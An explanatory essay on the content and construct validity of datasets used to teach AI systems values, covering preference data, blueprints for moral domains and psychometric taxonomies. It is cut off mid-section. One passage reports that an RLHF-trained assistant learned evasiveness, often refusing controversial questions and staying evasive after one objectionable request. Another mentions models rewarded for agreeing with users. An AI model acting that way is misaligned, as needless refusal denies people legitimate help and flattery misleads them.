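# Construct coverage and validity in datasets used to teach AI systems values

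## What a values dataset is and what validity means for one

A values dataset is a collection of examples, comparisons or principles that developers use to train an AI system towards certain values. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. A developer first trains such a model to predict text from a very large body of writing, from which it picks up language, knowledge and many moral habits. A second stage, post-training, uses much smaller and more deliberately chosen collections, including most values datasets, to shape how the model answers people. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes training data as the link between deciding which norms a model ought to follow and getting it to follow them. If a dataset covers honesty in business at length but omits the duties of adult children to ageing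 parents, its developers have left to chance what the model learns about those duties.

### The forms a values dataset takes

The simplest kind of values dataset attaches a verdict to each short scenario. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 labelled scenarios. In one, somebody asks, "Could you walk my dog now?" and the other person objects that the neighbours don't walk theirs. The label records whether that is a reasonable excuse.

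A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label recording which one an annotator preferred. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the pairs now known as HH-RLHF by paying crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness half of the data, workers were asked to mark the more harmful reply, and training treats the other reply as the preferred response. For example, if a worker asks for help with a bank robbery and one reply sketches a plan while the other declines, the worker should mark the plan, which makes the refusal the preferred response.

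Other datasets list the values that bear on a situation without giving a verdict. For telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists honesty as a value that opposes the lie and the friend's well-being as one that supports it. Its dataset, ValuePrism, links 218,000 values, rights and duties to 31,000 situations. People wrote the situations, and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, generated the values, rights and duties.

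Developers can also begin with written principles and have a model produce the examples. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this in *Constitutional AI* with about ten principles. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app. The model then follows one written instruction to identify what is harmful in its reply and a second to rewrite it. The rewritten reply calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, advises against it, and becomes a training example. Later the model compares pairs of replies against a principle and picks the better one, which yields preference pairs with no human label for harm. The principles have since grown into long documents. Anthropic said in January 2026 that its Claude models use their constitution to generate conversations, responses and rankings of responses for training later models. OpenAI's *An updated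 Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, presents a comparable public document, now arranged around five values.

### How a preference pair changes a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns annotators' choices into a change in the model by way of a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, $r$. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$ is

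$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

and developers adjust the reward model until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible. A chosen reply therefore ends up with a higher number than the rejected one beside it. The language model then writes fresh replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards the kind of reply that scores well. So the annotator's judgment about the bank robbery never reaches the language model directly. What reaches it is a score, and that score blends everything that tended to separate chosen from rejected replies across thousands of pairs, including moral content but also tone, length and confidence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the method presupposes a convergence between preferences, rewards and costs, although the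 social sciences have rarely settled their disputes about measuring preferences at the level of theory.

### Constructs, and two ways to miss them

Psychologists have worked for most of a century on the closely related problem of how to build a questionnaire for something nobody can observe directly. They call the abstract thing behind a test, such as depression, fairness or moral judgment, a construct. For a values dataset, the construct is the abstract thing its builders want the examples to capture, and the intended domain is the stated range of moral matters, people and situations that the examples should cover.

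Content validity is the degree to which the items are relevant to the intended domain and together represent all of it. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, divide it into four parts: how the test's developers define the domain, how fully the items represent it, how relevant each item is, and whether the procedure for writing and reviewing items was sound. Construct validity is broader. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, defines it as the accumulated evidence for interpreting scores as indicators of a construct. That evidence comes from the content of the items, how people arrive at their answers, how answers to different items relate to each other, how scores relate to other variables that should be associated with the construct, and the consequences of using the test. A depression questionnaire could contain every item that a panel of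 psychiatrists wanted and still lack construct validity if patients who recovered kept scoring as high as before.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), named two threats to construct validity and thought both were present in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that the assessment leaves out important parts of the construct. An example is a depression scale that covers sadness and guilt but omits withdrawal from friends and trouble getting through the day. A values dataset has the same fault when it leaves out important areas of morality. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorted examples from several preference datasets by the kind of claim that users made in them. The HH-RLHF examples were mostly about matters of fact, while Community Alignment, a multilingual preference dataset, had relatively more about morality and personal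 relationships. The comparison covers only examples that passed a filter for user claims, so it doesn't describe either dataset as a whole, but it gives a developer who wants to teach interpersonal ethics from HH-RLHF a reason to check whether the dataset covers those subjects well enough.

Messick's other threat, construct-irrelevant variance, is reliable variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. For example, questions about poor sleep and tiredness will raise the depression scores of new parents and people with thyroid disease, whatever their mood. There is an unusually clear example in values data, because the developers saw the effect in the trained model. They wanted to teach harmlessness, but crowdworkers judging replies to harmful requests tended to reward evasive ones, so the assistant also learned evasiveness, which accompanied harmlessness in the workers'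 choices but isn't part of it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues report that the assistant often refused controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

The same researchers concede that evasion might be a virtue in some contexts, and Messick warned that irrelevant variance is "a tricky and contentious issue". In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, politeness is irrelevant in a dataset that teaches moral judgment but relevant in one that teaches good conduct towards users. The builders therefore have to define the construct before anyone can decide what is irrelevant to it.

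The HH-RLHF team mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because the team was testing a training technique and did not want to prescribe definitions. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it creates a problem for anyone who later treats the labels as a record of values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values, although they answered three different questions. Checking each annotator for consistency will not expose the problem, since an annotator can consistently apply a private reading of the word.

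### Where training data differ from a test

As Messick insisted, validity belongs to the interpretation of a test score, not to the test itself. An arithmetic test might support the conclusion that a child can add, but not that the child will make a good engineer. AI researchers have begun to apply this idea to model benchmarks, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) does for measures of what models can do.

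A training dataset has no score of that kind. Its builders instead use the content of the examples to predict what the model will learn. For example, they expect several thousand honest answers to produce an honest model. This prediction can be wrong even when every example is impeccable, because the model may learn something narrower (honesty only about the topics in the examples), something related (a frank tone), or nothing new.

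A values dataset also differs from a test in the direction of cause. Lin describes a causal theory of validity on which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in whatever is being tested and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. On this theory, a person's depression causes their answers to a depression questionnaire. In training, the examples are meant to cause the attribute, such as honesty in a model. A values dataset is therefore more like a syllabus than an examination. It matters whether a syllabus covers the subject, but its coverage doesn't show what students have learned by the end of the course.

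Preference data complicate this picture because they also involve measurement. When an annotator picks a reply, developers treat the choice as evidence of what that person values, and psychologists have methods for examining this kind of inference from a response to an attribute. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the field should examine it before deciding how to combine the responses. Using PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human judgments, they removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A sizeable share of the labels therefore depended on who stayed in the sample, although the new verdicts are not necessarily the right ones, because a filter for consistency could also remove people who found the questions hard for good reasons. The validity of a preference dataset thus depends on two inferences, one linking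 annotators' values to their labels and another linking the labels to the model's behaviour, whereas the validity of a test depends on only one.

A dataset can be a good test but poor teaching material, as ETHICS shows. Hendrycks and colleagues offered it as a way to "measure, but not load, ethical knowledge", and thought it too small to load such knowledge soundly. They left out moral dilemmas and discarded scenarios on which annotators disagreed. This makes sense for a test, since an item without an agreed answer is hard to mark. But when the dataset is used for teaching, the same selection gives a model thousands of clear cases and no practice with unclear ones. ETHICS has been used this way. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned models on it before testing them, and its commonsense items are included in the Commonsense Norm Bank, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language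 Models* (2026) describes as a "textbook" of everyday ethics for AI.

### What carries over from testing

The builders of a values dataset can use, with little change, every check that psychologists make by inspecting test items. They can define the dataset's domain in writing. Independent experts can rate each example for relevance and look for missing topics, and reviewers can check whether the writing process kept out extraneous material. Messick and other theorists objected to the phrase "content validity" because it describes the items of a test and not the interpretation of scores. For the same reason, the idea can apply to a dataset, which has no scores. Where people supplied the labels, the methods for checking whether different groups understand a question in the same way also apply.

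Test builders usually choose items in proportion to the importance of each part of the domain, since the total score is meant to represent the whole. A training set might do better to concentrate its examples where the model goes wrong. Sencar and colleagues worked this way when they built NADA, an Arabic-English dataset grounded in Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Their experts put questions to three language models and kept a question only if at least one model gave an unacceptable answer. A topic could therefore be absent because nobody thought of it or because the models already handled it well. Readers can't tell which from the finished dataset, but they could from records of the discarded questions. The same example can also be more useful to one model than to another. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) concluded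 this about preference pairs after estimating how much each one influenced training. An audit of coverage done for one model may thus reveal little about what the same data would teach another.

The statistical methods of test validation need the most adaptation. Psychologists look for patterns in many people's answers to the same items, but a training example is not a scored question. The nearest substitute is to train models with and without the data and compare their behavior. In blind comparisons on 150 new questions, experts judging NADA preferred the model trained on its roughly 2,800 example answers over the baseline in 51.3% of judgments, and preferred the baseline in 14.4%. Adding about 5,400 preference pairs produced a much smaller margin, 28.0% to 20.9%, which was not statistically significant. Judging the dataset by its contents would have suggested a greater effect from the larger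 part. The pairs may have added little because their preferred answers were the experts' curated ones. An overall margin is also an average, so it could hide a topic on which training changed nothing.

Testing the trained model does not solve the problem of validity, because the test must also be valid. Lin cites an experiment in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a language model's apparent moral preferences. A developer who used such a test to check whether a dataset had worked might be measuring the effect of the labels rather than the model's values.

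### The question of authorship

A dataset can pass every check its builders think to run and still have gaps, because they also chose the domain and tend not to look for what they never thought to include. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and wanted a wider set of people to redevelop them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists its authors, including several Claude models. At NADA, seven experts shaped the framework, wrote the questions and approved the answers, with the stated aim of teaching that framework rather than representing Muslim opinion at large. This openness helps, and having few authors does not prove that a dataset is narrow, since a small group that knows its subject may cover it better than a large one that doesn't. But an outsider who reads only the finished examples cannot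 easily tell whether they cover the intended domain or just repeat their authors' concerns. What other evidence would show that a dataset covers its domain?

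## Stating the moral domain a dataset is meant to cover

Coverage is the proportion of a moral domain that a dataset includes, so measuring it requires stating the domain first. The choice of domain can change the result greatly. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) lists the moral topics in two surveys that poll people in many countries, the World Values Survey and one by the Pew Research Center. Pew's list has eight topics, including gambling, drinking alcohol and divorce. The World Values Survey has nineteen, including bribery, euthanasia and the death penalty. Only four topics appear on both lists. A dataset with plenty of examples on each of Pew's topics, and only those topics, would therefore cover all of Pew's list but 21% of the World Values Survey's. Neither list includes breaking a promise or neglecting an elderly parent.

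Test builders define the domain first. According to *Credentialing checklist*, the first three of four phases of test development in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American guidance, are setting out the test's purpose and the extent of its domain, writing specifications, and developing the items. Builders of values datasets sometimes collect whatever data is available and describe it afterwards. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that its training sets for different values vary in size because of availability and filtering, not deliberate balancing. This does little harm in a study that steers a model towards one value at a time, but the sizes are not a judgment about which values matter most.

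### From a construct to a grid

The usual tool for writing down a domain is a test blueprint, which specifies what a test should include and how much of each thing. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond describe school tests whose blueprints classify questions by both content area, such as geometry, and cognitive level, such as recalling a fact or applying it. *Evaluating the Definition of a Test Domain* points out that blueprints often cover only content and leave out the kind of thinking a question demands. A list of values is incomplete in the same way, because it doesn't specify where the values arise or what the model has to do about them.

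A fuller blueprint starts from facets, the ways in which moral situations differ, and gives each facet a set of levels. The most obvious facet is the value at stake, with levels such as honesty, fairness, care, loyalty, autonomy and respect for authority. (Psychologists dispute even the best-known lists of values, including Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a handful of types.) Situations also differ in who is affected, such as the user, a relative, a stranger, a child or an animal, and in their setting, such as family life, work, health care or public life. Another facet is whether one value points to the answer or two values conflict. Examples also differ in the kind of judgment they require. The ETHICS item about walking a dog requires a verdict on an excuse, ValuePrism's entry on lying to protect a friend lists considerations, and a third kind of example would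 give advice to somebody who has to act.

Each combination of levels is a cell. The cell for honesty, health care and conflict, for instance, would hold the case of a family who ask a doctor not to tell their father that he is dying. Builders should describe the levels precisely enough for two people to sort the same example into the same cell. They may leave some cells out because the combination makes no sense or they don't want to teach it. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond note that a good definition openly states which parts of a domain a test does not measure. If builders did the same for a values dataset, an outsider could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

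Independent experts should then review the blueprint, since a topic missing from the plan will probably be missing from the data too. There is no formula for writing a good blueprint. *What Do You Think You Are Measuring?* quotes Norman Webb, a specialist in educational assessment, who calls identifying a test's content "as much an art as it is a science". The paper suggests that this may be even truer when the construct isn't a form of knowledge or skill.

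### A dataset with every value and half the cells empty

Six values, four settings and two levels of conflict make 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 cells. Suppose a developer has 1,200 examples, 200 for each value. The table shows an invented distribution, with clear cases before each slash and conflicts after it.

| Value | Family | Work | Health care | Public life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 50 / 20 | 90 / 40 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
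| Fairness | 30 / 0 | 80 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 70 / 0 |
| Care | 70 / 30 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 40 | 0 / 0 |
| Loyalty | 110 / 40 | 30 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Autonomy | 40 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 90 / 50 | 20 / 0 |
| Respect for authority | 50 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 40 / 20 |

Of the 48 cells, 24 are empty, even though a count by value looks perfect, every setting has at least 150 examples, and 280 examples involve a conflict. The dataset has examples of honesty at home and at work but none in a hospital, and it has none about the fair allocation of scarce transplants. Simple counts could also miss much larger gaps. Six examples, one for each value, are enough to include every setting and both levels of conflict, but they would leave 42 cells empty.

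The model may still behave well where a cell is empty, by applying what it learned about honesty at work. The builders can use the grid to see where they are relying on that.

Real datasets have similar gaps. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a collection of 34,987 tweets labelled for five types of moral concern. The collection is carefully balanced between topics, but there are only seven of them, including the 2016 American presidential election, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo, so it is unlikely to cover loyalty between siblings or honesty with a patient. A dataset can also have too few examples of a particular value. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) uses dilemmas about the same five concerns from DailyDilemmas, an existing set of everyday moral dilemmas. That set had too few about authority and purity, so the paper adds dilemmas converted from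 Reddit posts.

Because the table has one row for each value, it doesn't show which values conflict with each other. A model that has seen honesty conflict with loyalty may never have seen it conflict with care. Six values form 15 pairs, so counting clear cases for each value and conflicts for each pair, in four settings, would take (6 + 15) × 4 = 84 cells. Crossing the original 48 cells with five groups of affected people and four kinds of judgment would take 960, which leaves little more than one example per cell. Builders therefore have to decide which facets to cross and which to count separately. It makes sense to cross a facet when they doubt that what a model learns at one level of it will transfer to another.

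### How much of each

A blueprint also needs a target weight for each cell. Equal weights would put 25 of the 1,200 examples in every cell, which sounds neutral but treats a rare and trivial problem as the equal of a common and serious one. *The pearls and pitfalls of setting high-quality multiple choice questions* describes a method for medical exams that multiplies how often a condition occurs by its implications for health. Applied to moral situations, with $f_c$ for the frequency of the situations in cell $c$, $s_c$ for their seriousness and $N$ for the size of the dataset, the method gives the number of examples as

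$$n_c = N \times \frac{f_c s_c}{\sum_k f_k s_k}$$

where the sum runs over all the cells. Suppose clear cases of honesty at work score 8 for frequency and 1 for seriousness, while conflicts over honesty in health care score 2 and 5. The products are 8 and 10. If the products for all 48 cells add up to 300, the dataset should have 32 examples of routine honesty at work and 40 of the hard medical cases. For training, a developer might add a third factor for how often the current model goes wrong, the basis on which the NADA team chose its questions.

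There is no register of how common different moral situations are, as there is for diseases. Chat logs record what people ask an assistant, which differs from what they face in life. Scoring how serious a situation is also requires moral judgment. A formula that combines frequency and seriousness therefore still reflects the dataset builders' priorities, but it expresses them as numbers that other people can dispute.

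Once the targets exist, builders can compare them with the data. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond describe an index, devised by the education researcher Andrew Porter, that amounts to the proportion of overlap between two grids. If $t_c$ is the target share of a cell and $d_c$ its actual share, the overlap is

$$\sum_c \min(t_c, d_c)$$

With equal targets, the invented dataset scores a perfect 1.00 on values alone and 0.48 across the 48 cells. Porter gave no threshold for an acceptable score, but Webb's method for comparing tests with school curricula has several, including at least six items for each broad strand of content and at least one item for half of the specific objectives. If values count as strands and cells as objectives, the invented dataset passes both. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond call the 50% criteria relatively lax even for school tests. A values dataset that passed with 24 of the 48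 cells empty would give little reassurance, so its builders should publish a list of the empty cells alongside any score.

### How often developers state a domain

The best large count covers benchmarks, the tests that researchers use to compare models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 522, which 29 experts read, keeping 445 for review. Of these, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned something whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness. The reviewers also found that 196 benchmarks were presented as measuring everything in their own definition and 253 as measuring only part of it. Narrow claims are acceptable, and they are easier to check than broad ones.

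Just over half of the benchmarks (55.2%) chose at least some items by defining a space of possible tasks and selecting within it, the closest practice in the review to using a blueprint. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was already available. These figures are approximate, because agreement between reviewers was only moderate on the 46 papers that two of them read. They also overstate how well benchmarks state their domains, since even a one-sentence definition of harmlessness would count as a definition. Bean and colleagues recommend that builders go further by specifying the scope, naming what they have excluded and, where a term is disputed, saying what it does not include.

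In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 (66.3%) did not define their moral terms. The definitions in the rest varied widely. Some described morality as a set of principles, others as social expectations, and several used "morality" and "moral value" as synonyms. These differences would change what a dataset is planned to cover, because someone who thinks of morality as principles will list rules and their exceptions, while someone who thinks of it as motivation will list motives. Only 16 papers discussed any ethical theory from philosophy in detail, while 49 relied on Moral Foundations Theory. Much of the field has therefore taken its list of values from a theory meant to explain why people's moral judgments differ, not to specify what a machine should be taught.

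In a newer study, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 94 papers on aligning AI with values. They report that 79% neither defined nor described "values", 82% used preferences as a stand-in, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant. The exact figures are uncertain. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but much of that agreement could be chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The sample also started from four papers on learning from preferences or training chat assistants, which may inflate the 82% figure. Still, two teams with different samples both found that most authors left the central term undefined.

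Developers can also describe a domain more broadly than their data justify. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documents for six families of models from five companies and found that they shared the aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Helpfulness meant qualities such as relevance, clarity and conciseness. Chalkidis complains that the literature often uses the word "value" to present narrow service goals as universal human values. But in the documents surveyed, most of the companies made no such claim. The exceptions were Anthropic, whose early constitution drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Alibaba, which wrote of "harmony with human values" in its report on Qwen 2. OpenAI stated in its report on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that the model followed the preferences of a specific group and not human values in general.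 All these documents predate the longer statements of principle that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026.

A developer can fix some coverage problems by claiming that a dataset covers a narrower domain. Having no examples about duties to ageing parents is a serious gap in a dataset meant to cover human values, but it may not be a gap in one meant to cover only good service from a chat assistant.

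Chalkidis also found that companies seldom said what should happen when their aims conflict. OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but it told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An example where these aims conflict could therefore get one label in training and the opposite label in testing. A blueprint should state how labellers are to resolve each kind of conflict, or that the choice is theirs.

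### What people value or what they ought to value

Two teams could agree on every facet and still disagree about the right answers. Descriptive ethics records the moral views people hold, and normative ethics tries to work out which views are justified. Vida and colleagues warn that researchers often slip from the first to the second by collecting opinions, training a model on them, and using the model to judge new situations. The best-known case is Delphi, which its makers called descriptive, though critics objected that its outputs were normative judgments. An act isn't right just because many people think it is, so a record of opinion cannot by itself justify a model's judgments.

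There is still a good case for a descriptive target. Philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory, and a developer has no obvious authority to choose one for millions of users. Democratically negotiated norms have a legitimacy that a company's principles lack. A descriptive dataset is also easier to check, because a survey can show whether it matches the views of the population it is meant to represent.

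Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that faithfully representing what people value would be dangerous. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and survey results from Iraq and Lebanon in which fewer than half of respondents said taking a bribe is never justifiable. They also point out that people say they want accurate answers but reward a model for agreeing with them. Some of their other evidence is weaker, such as the finding that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, since people can believe this and still disapprove of it.

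They propose a fixed floor instead. A model should aim to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful, and should adapt to local views only above that floor, for example on how to balance the individual against the family. They respond to the objection that the floor is a product of Western culture by arguing that each part of it can be judged against something other than opinion, such as the facts for accuracy and results for competence.

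The reply is convincing for accuracy but less so for the punishment of children. By Kazeev and Phan's own figures, smacking at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring lawfulness would not exclude it there. Requiring competence might, given the evidence that smacking harms children's development, but on their account the user's goal determines which results count. Someone still has to decide that the child's welfare matters more than what the parent wants, and that decision can't be derived from an external measure.

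The choice of target changes what an auditor should look for. If the target is descriptive, a dataset that omits the views of parents who favour smacking has a gap. The blueprint also needs another facet for whose judgment each example records, so covering five populations would increase the number of cells from 48 to 240. Under Kazeev and Phan's target, examples that endorse smacking would be contamination, and an auditor should worry more about a shortage of cases in which the truth is unwelcome to the user. Separating kinds of judgment in the blueprint would resolve part of the dispute, because a model can learn to report accurately that many parents approve of smacking without learning to recommend it.

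### Values or norms

A related dispute is about whether a list of values is the right kind of target at all. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish values, which are broad priorities such as avoiding harm, from norms, the principles that turn those priorities into a judgment in a particular case. They define the value problem as predicting

$$P(j \mid q, \pi)$$

the distribution of judgments $j$ that a population $\pi$ would give on a moral question $q$. The norm problem is to produce a judgment together with a justification that validly derives it from the principles of some moral theory $T$, applied to the morally relevant features of the question. A model could match public opinion perfectly without being able to justify a single answer, or reason soundly from a theory to a conclusion that most people reject.

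Two people who care equally about harm may disagree completely about what to do. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a follower of Kant refuses to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent. People can also interpret fairness differently. A manager who wants to divide a bonus fairly could give equal shares, reward contribution, or follow whatever procedure the team agreed on in advance. A thousand examples labeled "fairness" might all teach only one of these approaches.

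Kierans and colleagues sorted nine benchmarks in a table, four under descriptive ethics and five under normative ethics. The descriptive group includes the Moral Machine, a large experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars, which assessed values without engaging normative theory. In the normative group, MoralLens examines models' reasoning and sorts the reasons they give into 16 types, but it shares no vocabulary of norms with other benchmarks. None of the nine had everything the researchers consider necessary for evaluating norms: a shared vocabulary, a check on the reasoning, and a test of whether the model notices which features of a situation matter. The researchers chose the benchmarks themselves, so the table is more an illustration of their argument than a survey of the field.

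When a dataset's target is open to interpretation, papers may classify it differently, as they do with ETHICS. Kierans and colleagues place it in the descriptive group. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) lists it both among benchmarks that draw on prescriptive moral theories and among those that take everyday scenarios from social media. Each description fits part of the dataset, because philosophical theories shaped many of the scenarios, while agreement among annotators determined which ones stayed.

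Defenders of targeting values can argue that it is at least feasible. Psychologists have tested questionnaires for values, and Kierans and colleagues concede that no comparable resource exists for norms. Building one for norms would mean choosing among theories whose own supporters disagree about what those theories imply. Many people also act well without being able to derive their conduct from a principle. But a developer wants the model to handle situations missing from the data, and a value alone gives little guidance there.

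Kierans and colleagues tie values to description and norms to philosophy, but both values and norms can be either described or justified. An anthropologist can record a community's norms, and Kazeev and Phan's floor is a claim about which values an AI ought to have. A blueprint should therefore state whether the dataset covers values or norms, and whether it covers those people actually hold or follow or those that are justified. Suppose a family wants the doctor to hide their father's prognosis. A dataset about the values people hold needs judgments from places where families usually decide such things and from places where patients do. A dataset about the norms people follow needs the local exceptions, such as who may speak for the patient and when. If the target is justified values, the builders have to defend the weight they give to honesty against the father's peace of mind. If it is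 justified norms, the dataset needs versions of the case in which the father has asked not to know or must soon choose a treatment, so that the model can learn which facts change the answer.

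## How psychologists test a taxonomy of values

The rows of a blueprint usually come from a taxonomy, a list of value categories with an account of how they relate to each other. Psychologists have tested two taxonomies in dozens of countries, and each has passed some hard tests and failed others. Shalom Schwartz's circle of basic values describes the goals people find important in life, some of which, such as pleasure and power, have little to do with morality. Moral Foundations Theory covers only judgments of right and wrong.

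### Where the list came from

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph built Moral Foundations Theory from existing theories. They reviewed evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology, and proposed five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*). The theory's founders later set criteria for adding to the list. A foundation should be common in people's judgments of others, trigger an automatic feeling, appear in many cultures, show signs of being partly innate and fit an established evolutionary explanation. A concern such as patient confidentiality might fail the last criterion but still matter a great deal in a hospital.

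*Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* traces Schwartz's framework to a 1970s survey in which Milton Rokeach asked people to rank 18 ultimate goals and, separately, 18 ways of behaving. Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky added a theory that values grow out of three needs, those of the body, of dealing with other people and of society. *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* reports seven types of value, the same ones in Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States as in earlier samples from Germany and Israel. Schwartz had ten by *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), where he asked whether anyone could identify a comprehensive set, and there are now 19. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) compare values to the colours of a colour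 circle, which blend into one another, so on this view the number 19 reflects how finely researchers chose to divide the circle rather than how many values exist.

Researchers can also start from a dictionary, assuming that a language will have words for whatever its speakers care about. Personality psychologists found their five broad traits largely this way. The method limits the researcher's influence on the list, but it favours concerns that a single word can express, and these differ between languages. Chinese, for example, has an everyday word, *xiao*, for children's duty to their parents, while English speakers need a phrase.

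Another approach is to collect moral situations from ordinary people and write the categories afterwards. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) used posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Three of the researchers read about 400 posts, drafted a list of categories and revised it while coding another 100. The final list had 29 types of dilemma, including broken promises, invasions of privacy and expecting too much of a partner. The researchers' own outlook still shaped the list, but the posts could include dilemmas that their theories would not have led them to expect.

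A poorly derived list of values may still look sensible. One warning sign is that the people who proposed the categories also wrote all the test items.

### Whether coders agree

If two people keep putting the same case in different categories, a taxonomy is of little use for sorting examples. Researchers therefore give coders written definitions, ask them to label the same cases independently and compare the results. Cohen's kappa corrects the result for agreement by chance:

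$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ the agreement expected from guessing. The correction matters most when one category dominates. *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, 2014) sorted reports of everyday moral events into eight categories, and care accounted for half of all events. Two coders who guessed at random in the same proportions as the final results would agree about 30% of the time. If real coders agreed on 80% of reports, kappa would be 0.71.

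Yudkin and colleagues used a looser standard. They asked 1,227 people to code 5,090 posts, with at least three readers for nearly every post, and at least two readers chose the same type for 88.2% of posts. But readers could choose several types, and chose nearly three on average. If three readers each picked three of the 29 types at random, at least two would share a type about 66% of the time, so the agreement is better than chance, but by less than the 88.2% figure suggests.

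When a taxonomy is wrong, agreement between coders may be close to chance, or coders may repeatedly confuse two categories, which suggests that the difference between them exists only in the definitions. High agreement does not show that the categories are useful, though, since coders given a list of birthdays would agree perfectly on everyone's star sign. If a category is missing, coders should often choose "other". The readers of the Reddit posts chose one of the supplied types 99.7% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete because some types are very broad. One type, doing something that another person in a relationship disapproves of, fitted 44.2% of all posts.

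### Whether answers group as the taxonomy predicts

Schwartz's current questionnaire contains 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of the 19 values, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them. If three items measure the same value, people who give a high rating to one should tend to give high ratings to the other two. Factor analysis tests this by treating each answer as the product of a few underlying factors:

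$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_{jk} f_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Person $i$'s answer to item $j$ is $x_{ij}$, and $f_{ik}$ is how strongly that person holds value $k$. The loading $\lambda_{jk}$ is how strongly the item is linked to the value, $\tau_j$ is the item's baseline, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the part of the answer that the values don't explain. In an exploratory analysis, researchers estimate every loading from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, they use the taxonomy to fix most loadings at zero in advance, then check how well the equation reproduces the correlations in the data.

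In the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), for example, Atari and colleagues divided fairness into equality and proportionality, which means reward according to contribution. An item about the world being better if everyone earned the same has a loading of 0.88 on equality, and one about equal incomes reducing society's problems has a loading of 0.86. The predicted correlation between these two items is the product of their loadings, about 0.76 if the small loadings on other factors are ignored. An item about hard workers deserving more money has a loading of 0.72 on proportionality. Across 19 countries, the equality and proportionality scales had an average correlation of only 0.21, so the hard-work item should correlate with the equal-earnings item at about 0.88 × 0.21 × 0.72, or 0.13. If fairness were a single concern and the loadings stayed the same, the predicted correlation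 would be 0.63.

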